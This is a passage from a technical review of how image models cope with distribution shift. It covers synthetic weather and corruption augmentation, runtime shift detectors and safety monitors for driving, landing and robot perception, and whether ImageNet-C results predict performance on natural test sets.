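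In CARLA, a driving simulator, the same approach improved Faster R-CNN by 14.6 points in fog and 16.1 at night, compared with 2.0 and 6.8 on real photographs. The model also lost 4.3 points in clear weather. Gains in simulated weather are therefore a poor guide to the size of gains on real roads, which have mostly been small, as they were with rendered rain.

Training on the same weather as the test isn't always best either. Shapiro and colleagues trained object detectors on clear images plus real photographs of a single weather condition. When tested in fog, the detector trained with fog scored 44.6, while the one trained with snow scored 51.4 and the one trained with rain scored 51.1. The objects and streets in the training images probably mattered more here than the fog.

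### Strong augmentation in medical imaging

Augmentation has had more success with microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue to make cells stand out, then scan them. Stains and scanners differ, so a network trained at one hospital may fail on images from another. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this with StrongAugment, which applies two to five random operations to each training image, such as large changes of colour, brightness or sharpness. They made the ranges of these changes as wide as possible and did not tune them on any dataset.

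Researchers trained networks to recognise prostate cancer in images from 30 patients in Helsinki, using either StrongAugment or one of three milder augmentation methods. All the networks did similarly well on an unaltered Dutch dataset. But when they altered the dataset's colours or brightness, networks trained with the milder methods sometimes did no better than guessing. Networks trained with StrongAugment performed much better, even under noise and JPEG compression, which weren't part of their training.

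The researchers also tested the networks on real differences between laboratories. They sent tissue from three new patients to four laboratories, used three types of glass slide and scanned every slide with two machines, which gave 72 cases. StrongAugment's AUROC exceeded that of RandAugment, a common method, by at least 0.03 in 24 cases. It exceeded that of a version of RandAugment designed for tissue stains by at least 0.03 in 10 cases, and that of TrivialAugment in 28. It was at least 0.03 lower in only one case.

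The 72 cases show how the networks handle different equipment, but three patients are too few to show much about how the disease itself varies, and a single pathologist labelled all the slides. Still, the result fits Mintun's findings. A different stain or scanner mainly changes colour and sharpness, which simple pixel operations imitate well. Snow also covers parts of the scene, and training on colour changes can't prepare a model for that.

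### Cleaning the image or adapting the model

Another option is to clean up the image instead of retraining the model. In *Robust ADAS*, Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024) trained a network to turn foggy, rainy and snowy driving images back into clear ones. With this step, a small YOLOv8 detector's mAP in extreme fog rose from 4% to 70%, close to its 80% on clear images. One cleaning network can serve every vision model in a car, so developers don't have to retrain them all, and the driver can see the cleaned image too.

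But imgaug generated the weather effects in both the training and test images, and the study includes no real fog. It also doesn't compare cleaning the images with retraining the detector on the same images. Cleaning can make results worse when the disturbance isn't the kind the program was built to remove, as when noise removal raised ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C. It also adds computation to every frame and can't reliably restore a pedestrian completely hidden by thick fog.

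Test-time adaptation instead changes the model during use. The model might adjust its parameters to become more confident about incoming images, or train on its own predictions as if they were labels. Developers don't have to guess the weather in advance. Maharana and colleagues describe two main risks when conditions keep changing. The model can forget what it learned in its original training, and training on wrong predictions can lead to further mistakes. Another difficulty for a safety-critical system is that the adapted model is no longer the one its developers tested before release.

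## How are simulated disturbances used to build and test shift detectors?

A vision model gives an answer for every image, including one so foggy that the answer is little better than a guess. Developers can leave the tested model unchanged and add a second program that warns when the model's answers may be unreliable. A shift detector does this by comparing incoming images with the training data. A runtime monitor decides whether to trust the model's output, and may use a shift detector to do so. Developers need unusual images to build either one, and the easiest way to get them is to alter ordinary images.

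### Scoring one image or testing a window

Many detectors give each image a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the largest probability it assigns to any class. It takes almost no computation, but neural networks can assign full confidence to wrong answers. Other detectors measure how far an image's features, the values inside the network, lie from those of training images, for example with the Mahalanobis distance. Box monitors record the range of each value during training and flag any value outside it. Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests a shift.

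Some changes show up only in many images together. If a lens slowly gets dirtier, each picture may be no dimmer than some of the training images, but fifty dim pictures in a row would be unusual. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard way to notice this. A program reduces each image to a few numbers, such as the class probabilities, and compares the latest window of images with a reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, using the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

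$$Z = \sup_z \big|F_P(z) - F_Q(z)\big|.$$

$F_P(z)$ is the share of reference images with a value of at most $z$, and $F_Q(z)$ is the share in the window. If 20% of the reference images and 55% of those in the window have a confidence of 0.8 or less, $Z$ is at least 0.35. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. With $d$ numbers per image there are $d$ tests, so the program raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/d$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

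Comparing every window of images with a large reference sample is slow. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead calculate in advance the share of ordinary images on which the model's confidence should exceed a given level, and raise an alarm when the share in a window is clearly lower. They report that this takes about 100,000 times less computation.

Windows also delay detection. A window of 64 images takes about two seconds to fill at 30 images per second, but over a minute at one image per second. Window tests are therefore better suited to detecting a deteriorating lens than to detecting a single frame in which glare hides a pedestrian.

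### Altered images as training examples

A detector can learn what an unusual image looks like from edited copies of its own training images. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, did this with contrastive learning, which normally teaches a network to give similar features to two randomly cropped or recoloured copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs. Their method adds rotation:

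1. The program makes four versions of each photograph, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. It makes two random copies of each version by cropping, mirroring and recolouring.
3. The network learns to give the two copies of a version similar features, and to separate them from everything else, including the other rotations of the same photograph.
4. It also learns to name the rotation.

The basic score for a new image $x$ combines its similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$ with the size of its feature list $z(x)$:

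$$s(x) = \max_m\ \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \|z(x)\|.$$

A low score suggests an outlier. The full method adds up these scores over the four rotations and includes a score from the rotation-naming task.

In one test, the network trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as cars, and had to recognise the other nine as outliers. CSI's average AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. Contrastive learning without rotation scored 87.9%. The score fell to 76.5% when rotation was used as an ordinary augmentation, so that the network learned to treat rotated copies as the same image. Gaussian noise also helped when the network treated noisy copies as outliers (89.3%) and hurt when it treated them as equivalent (85.5%). Teaching a model to ignore a disturbance may therefore make its features less useful for detecting outliers.

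The best edit depends on the images. Rotating a photograph of a car makes it look odd, but rotating one of fabric usually doesn't. On a dataset of textures, rotation made detection worse, while Gaussian noise improved it. Tack and colleagues recommend choosing an edit that an ordinary contrastive network can already tell apart from the originals. Their tests provide little evidence about fog, darkness or a failing camera because they used new kinds of object and texture.

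### Altered images for setting the threshold

Developers can set a detector's threshold using ordinary images alone. If 5% of them exceed it during development, about 5% should do so in use as long as nothing changes. This controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many shifted images the detector will miss. Developers can use altered images to estimate that. For example, they might adjust the threshold until the detector catches 95% of blurred images, then check how many clear ones it flags.

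Using simulated disturbances to set a detector's threshold seems to be less common. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) mentions a method that perturbs a network's inputs, observes which answers remain correct, and uses the results to set a distance threshold. But *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues) allows only training data for setting the threshold, because developers can't know which disturbances will occur in use. A threshold that catches 95% of blurred images, for example, may catch far fewer foggy ones.

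The SENA monitor uses the classifier's mistakes on the training set as examples of failure. For each class, it stores the features of typical correct predictions. It compares how far these features are from one another with how far they are from the features of misclassified images. The two sets of distances overlap, and SENA sets its alarm threshold at the mean of the overlapping distances plus one standard deviation. During use, it raises an alarm if a new image's average distance from the stored features exceeds the threshold.

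### The 2021 monitor benchmark

Altered images are most often used as test data. For a 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues built 79 test sets from CIFAR-10 and two collections of traffic signs. The sets covered new classes, adversarial perturbations, noise, severe sensor faults, and shifts such as rotation, snow and fog. The noise and shift sets used 19 transformations at two strengths. The researchers tested three monitors on LeNet, a small, old type of classifier: a reconstruction monitor called ALOOC, a box monitor called Outside-the-Box, and ODIN, which uses rescaled confidence. They tuned all three without any altered images.

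The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection, 0 for guessing and −1 if every decision is wrong. These are the results for the strongest snow and fog:

| Test images | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German traffic signs, snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German traffic signs, fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

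The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and found no statistically significant difference between the three. On traffic signs, ALOOC was very good at detecting snow but worse than guessing at detecting fog, which shows that testing with only one disturbance can be misleading.

The false-alarm and miss columns seem to be swapped in the published error rates for ALOOC on traffic signs. The false-alarm rate is listed as 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, and the miss rate as 29% in both. But false alarms concern unaltered images, which should be much the same in both tests, while the miss rate should depend on the weather. If the columns are swapped, ALOOC caught all the snowy signs, missed 93% of the foggy ones and flagged 29% of the unaltered ones. Fog smooths an image, which may make it easier to rebuild. A swap would not affect the correlations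 in the table.

The monitors also hurt performance on ordinary images. LeNet alone had a coefficient of 0.96 on unaltered German traffic signs, but the combined score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both the classifier and the monitors are old.

### What counts as a correct alarm?

Suppose a camera produces a slightly blurred picture of a stop sign, and the classifier still labels it correctly. A shift detector should flag the image because the blur is a shift, but a program meant to detect wrong answers should not.

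| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | No alarm | Alarm only for error detection |
| Shifted image | Alarm only for shift detection | Alarm for both |

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue for judging monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions, because a model can handle some shifted images safely and still fail on ordinary ones. They still want testers to include every disturbance identified as likely in a safety analysis, since a monitor may catch errors in fog but miss them in snow.

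Dario and colleagues propose shift detection as a precaution. One monitor would examine only the incoming data and reject unfamiliar images before the model processes them, since a correct answer in untested conditions may be luck. It would not use the model's internal values, because an alarm based on them doesn't show whether the image or the model is at fault. A separate monitor would look for errors.

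If an alteration is so strong that the model always fails, detecting shifted images is the same as detecting errors, and if it is so weak that the model never fails, every alarm about a shifted image is a false alarm for error detection. Ferreira and colleagues therefore tested SENA at strengths where the classifier was clearly impaired but still better than guessing. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the coefficient for detecting errors was 0.65 for Outside-the-Box, 0.57 for SENA and 0.20 for plain confidence. On partly transparent images, plain confidence did slightly better than both, with 0.46.

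### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system. Safety gain is the harm it prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to its alarms. In the simplest version, each is a share of all $n$ images. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, $y$ the correct one, and $m(x)=1$ an alarm:

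$$\mathrm{SG}=\frac{\#\{f(x)\neq y,\ m(x)=1\}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{RH}=\frac{\#\{f(x)\neq y,\ m(x)=0\}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{AC}=\frac{\#\{f(x)= y,\ m(x)=1\}}{n}.$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. This version treats all errors alike, but the general definition can weight them differently, because misreading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit is much worse than misreading a 30 limit as 20.

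Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness. One used the classifier's features and the other an autoencoder's. The first correctly rejected 7.4% of the images (its safety gain) and wrongly rejected 15.4% (its availability cost), so about 32% of its alarms were right. The classifier was wrong on about 32% of all the images, so rejecting images at random would have been right as often. The autoencoder monitor caught more errors, with a safety gain of 18.4%, but its availability cost was 30.4%, so only 38% of its alarms were right.

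Scores for single images can also badly misrepresent the effect on a moving vehicle. The researchers ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped in front of a car, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise added to the camera images. A monitor stopped the car if contrast fell too low or bounding boxes appeared implausibly. Measured frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7% and an availability cost of only 6.5%. Over whole simulations, however, it cut the car's running time by 80% and prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of simulations without it. One alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation, so even rare false alarms greatly reduced running time.

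### Monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors for a YOLOv5 model that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned approach. The second measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third, a box monitor, examines the values behind each predicted runway box. The model's answer counts as correct only if it finds the runway with an IoU of at least 0.7 and draws no false box.

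These are the results on 2,212 unaltered synthetic images, with the share of correct alarms calculated from the published figures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
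| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but also rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily. Rejecting images at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the position and image-property monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors. But they were designed to enforce operating limits, and by that standard many of their alarms on images without errors may have been correct.

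The researchers then applied five ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities. These are some of the results:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Image properties: safety gain | Image properties: availability cost | Internal values: safety gain | Internal values: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, weakest | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
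| Frosted blur, middle | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under the weakest noise, the image-property monitor rejected practically every image, although the model got 68% of them right. It detected the shift almost perfectly but was useless for detecting errors, because it never accepted a correct answer. It was much worse at detecting frosted blur, and at the middle severity it caught only about 16% of the model's errors.

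The internal-value monitor caught 6% of the errors under the strongest noise while rejecting 46% of the correct answers. It examines the values behind predicted boxes, so it may have had nothing to examine when noise made the model miss the runway.

Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable to reject many corrupted images because the conditions that corrupt them are rare. That is reasonable, but it makes false alarms in ordinary conditions matter even more. They conclude that the monitors currently reject too many images for safety-critical use.

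### How many alarms are right?

Consider a shift detector that catches 95% of shifted images and raises an alarm on 5% of normal ones. If 1% of 10,000 images are shifted, it catches 95 of the 100 shifted images and flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of shifted images, $r$ the share of these that the detector catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

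$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Now suppose a tester alters half of the 10,000 images. The same detector catches 4,750 shifted images and flags 250 normal ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. This share is high because the test contains 50 times as many shifted images as real use does, not because the detector has improved. In the 2021 benchmark, the researchers altered the whole dataset but kept only a fifth of the original images as ordinary examples, which would raise the share of correct alarms to about 99%.

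AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common shifted images are. The number of false alarms per hour of normal operation is more useful. At 30 images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 5,400 false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms in the example to be right.

### Warning before a robot fails

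In a robot study, a detector had a high AUROC but gave frequent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran 100 simulated attempts at five tasks in each condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

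They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on OpenVLA's internal values to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The best of three probes, each trained on a different layer, had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed attempts with the rectangle. Another method, which checked whether OpenVLA's actions varied under small image changes, did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.496. When the researchers applied the same probe to shifted camera images without retraining, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Some of what the probe had learned therefore carried over to the new disturbance, but much of its success depended on the original one.

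Even the 0.972 may be too high. The training and test attempts had the same starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar situations. Its average precision, which does depend on how rare the target steps are, was only 0.352.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs. At that threshold, the probe gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per unaltered attempt. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails without any disturbance, but an operator would still face several interruptions per task.

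A third disturbance, changed colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so it couldn't be used to test the probe. This result is odd because the robot failed 43 times with unaltered images. The paper gives no explanation.

### Monitoring a slow decline

An alarm on every shifted image is unnecessary if the developer only wants to know when to retrain the model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, instead track the model's average error since deployment. An alarm is correct if this average, $\bar R_t$, has exceeded the original error $R_0$ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

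$$\bar R_t > R_0 + \epsilon.$$

The monitor needs a few correct labels during operation. In the experiment, it received one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images at each step. A larger network predicted the missing labels, and the labelled images were used to measure how far such predictions distorted the estimated error. For example, if the error rate based on predicted labels is 12%, but a comparison on labelled images shows that this method underestimates the error by 3 points, the corrected estimate is 15%. The monitor raises an alarm only when a cautious lower bound on the current average error exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus the tolerance.

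In the image experiment, the researchers gradually increased Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images from none to severity 2. Because they controlled the noise, they knew that the average error crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the labelled images. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

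The guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. This avoids the steady stream of false alarms in the base-rate example, although the limit in the experiment was a generous 25%. However, the monitor responds slowly. If a model has a 5% error rate for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, with a tolerance of 5 points, its average error since deployment crosses the limit only after another 334 steps. This may be fast enough for deciding whether to retrain a model, but not for braking a car.

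### From synthetic noise to natural change

None of these studies tuned a shift detector on synthetic noise and then tested it on natural shifts, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether a detector tuned on one works on the other. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, at least show that a natural shift can be hard to detect. They trained classifiers on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on two independently collected datasets, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes the datasets shared. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% on RESISC45 to 84.4% on UCMerced.

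Six detectors that scored single images had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 on this shift. At a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. If 1% of images were shifted, only about 1% of the flagged images would be shifted, which is little better than choosing images at random.

Window tests generally did better, especially as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. But the main results include detection rates only for shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. Also, every image in these windows came from the other dataset, which makes the shift easier to detect than one that affects only a few images in each window.

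The results on synthetic images suggest that developers shouldn't expect a detector's performance on one disturbance to transfer well to others. ALOOC's success with snow didn't extend to fog, and OpenVLA's probe became much weaker when the disturbance changed. The aircraft monitor detected even the weakest noise because noise strongly changes simple properties such as the number of edges. A new region or season may change those properties very little and still cause errors.

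A detector may also respond to traces left by image-processing software instead of the intended change. Tack and colleagues found that incorrect resizing had left artefacts in two popular sets of outlier images. When they corrected the sets, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3% on one and from 97.6% to 93.3% on the other. An older method based on recognising rotations fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on the first set. As with generative editors, testers can check for this by running the same processing without adding a disturbance.

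## Do synthetic tests predict how image classifiers handle new photographs?

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so it keeps their objects, backgrounds and viewpoints. A new photograph can differ in all of these without containing any noise or fog. If classifiers that withstand corruptions also handled new photographs better, developers could rely much more on synthetic tests. In 2020 and 2021, three groups of researchers reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether such classifiers do, partly because they measured different things.

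### Natural test sets for ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have built several collections of unaltered images that show the same classes as ImageNet:

| Test set | Images | Main change from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | None intended |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, with 113 ImageNet classes | Rotation, background and viewpoint |
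| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people | Source of the images, and small changes between frames |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Chosen for difficulty |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | Texture and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Colour, texture and style |

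People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2, the newer set of photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites an initial estimate that accuracy drops by 11% to 14%, and a later analysis that puts the drop at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the photographs were selected.

Classifiers get two scores on the video sets. The first is accuracy on a single frame from each group. The second measures the worst case, counting a group as wrong if the classifier fails on any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.

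ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because its images were selected using one particular model, a ResNet-50. Classifiers less accurate than that model do little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues give an example of two classifiers. Model A is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, and Model B is right on 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift while Model A loses 5, a difference that the shifted scores alone don't show.

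Instead of subtracting the clean error, as the relative mCE does, the researchers calculate how accurate a model should be on the new images, given its clean accuracy. They fit a curve $\beta$ to the results of models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness measures. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below this curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

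where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are converted to logits, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose that ordinary models lose 0.6 on the logit scale:

| | Clean accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
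| Model A | 80% | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 points |

A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers clean accuracy so much that the model gets worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

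where $f'$ is the model trained with the method and $f$ is the same model without it. Adversarially trained models, for example, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Ignoring clean accuracy can make a corruption test look much more informative than it is. An earlier study of video frames found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness in video. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 after accounting for clean accuracy, although they also used more carefully cleaned video data. One of their models, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point when the test images' saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On the video frames,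 it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

### A correlation of 0.24

The 2020 study covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models include 78 used for the baseline curve, 86 with a robustness intervention, such as special augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. Among the non-baseline models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For adversarial perturbations, it was −0.05.

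Individual models show how weak the connection is. The corrupted accuracy below is an average over 38 corruption tests, some of which apply the same corruption once in memory and once through the published files:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
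| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152 (BiT) trained on 21,841 classes | 85.2% | 67.3% | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram images | 85.4% | 65.5% | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-B8 with adversarial training and AutoAugment | 85.4% | 71.9% | 0.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together gained almost 17 points on corrupted images but less than one on ImageNetV2. Training on more data was the only approach that improved robustness on several natural test sets, but it didn't always work, as the BiT model shows.

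The table also suggests caution about the 0.24 correlation. For ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and nearly every model in the study falls within about two points of the curve. That left very little difference between models to predict, and a correlation depends on such differences. The result is good evidence that these training methods didn't help on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence about shifts that separate models more.

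Taori and colleagues also point out that a low correlation for the average doesn't rule out a higher one for a single corruption. These are some of the correlations for the published files. The study's detailed breakdown gives the ImageNetV2 figure for the average as 0.25 instead of 0.24:

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, single frames | ImageNet-Vid, worst frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
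| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

Brightness was the best predictor for ImageNetV2, but it was one of more than 40 synthetic tests, so its lead may be partly luck. When the program applied the brightness change in memory, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34. Training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes didn't help, as its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.3. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* compares synthetic and real conditions in segmentation, and there brightness is one of the weaker predictors and snow one of the better ones.

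The negative correlation for fog probably comes from the adversarially trained models. Their predictions are unusually stable from frame to frame, but adversarial training tends to make models worse on low-contrast images, and the benchmark's fog mainly lowers contrast.

### Paintings, blurry photographs and French shops

Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early draft of the 2020 study, arguing that augmentation can help with natural shifts. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of ImageNet-R. AugMix lowered the error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. Using both barely changed the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the gain can't come from generally better recognition. Adding simple speckle noise to the training images lowered the ImageNet-R error only to 62.1%.

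They attribute the gain to texture. Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture, which a painting or an embroidered toy doesn't share with the real object. Augmentations that distort texture may push the network to use shape instead.

The researchers also collected 1,000 blurry photographs by searching Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry". Larger models, more training data, varied augmentation and self-attention (a mechanism that connects distant parts of an image) all helped on both ImageNet-C and these photographs. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error on the photographs. These results are the study's most direct support for the benchmark because blur is one of the conditions that ImageNet-C simulates. The study doesn't include a matching set of photographs with real fog, snow or sensor noise, so its description of the results as a "resounding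 validation" of synthetic benchmarks goes too far.

Augmentation helped little on two other datasets in the same study. One contains shopfronts from Google Street View, which the classifier must label by type of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops had an error of 27.2% on similar images, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on shops in France. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing the texture of training images doesn't teach a network what French shops look like. The other dataset shows clothes at different sizes, from different viewpoints and with different parts hidden. No method improved results there by more than its better performance on unshifted images would explain.

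### A more balanced choice of corruptions

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a different list of corruptions would predict natural shifts better. They started with 40 candidates and measured how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on either one also protects it against the other.

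For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be networks trained on each, and let $s$ be an ordinary network. $R_c^m$ is the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. The overlap is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

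Suppose training on defocus blur gives 60% of the protection against motion blur that training on motion blur itself gives, and the figure for the reverse case is 40%. The overlap is then 0.5, the average of the two. Mintun and colleagues used a related idea when they found that augmentation helps most on corruptions similar to it, but they measured similarity from a network's internal values instead of from the benefits of training.

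A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. The categories were spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. They also applied to 21 other models, where robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

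The researchers then drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several recipes and calculated how well each benchmark's results matched those on natural test sets. The last column gives the range for the two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P:

| Natural test set | 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | Existing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
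| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted results on natural photographs better than six from two categories, and eighteen did better still. When the researchers swapped corruptions so that some categories had many more members than others, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68. ImageNet-C has this kind of imbalance because it includes three similar types of noise.

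The improvement over existing benchmarks is clear for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. There is hardly any difference for ObjectNet, and the existing benchmarks are better for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues do not explain the ImageNetV2 result.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

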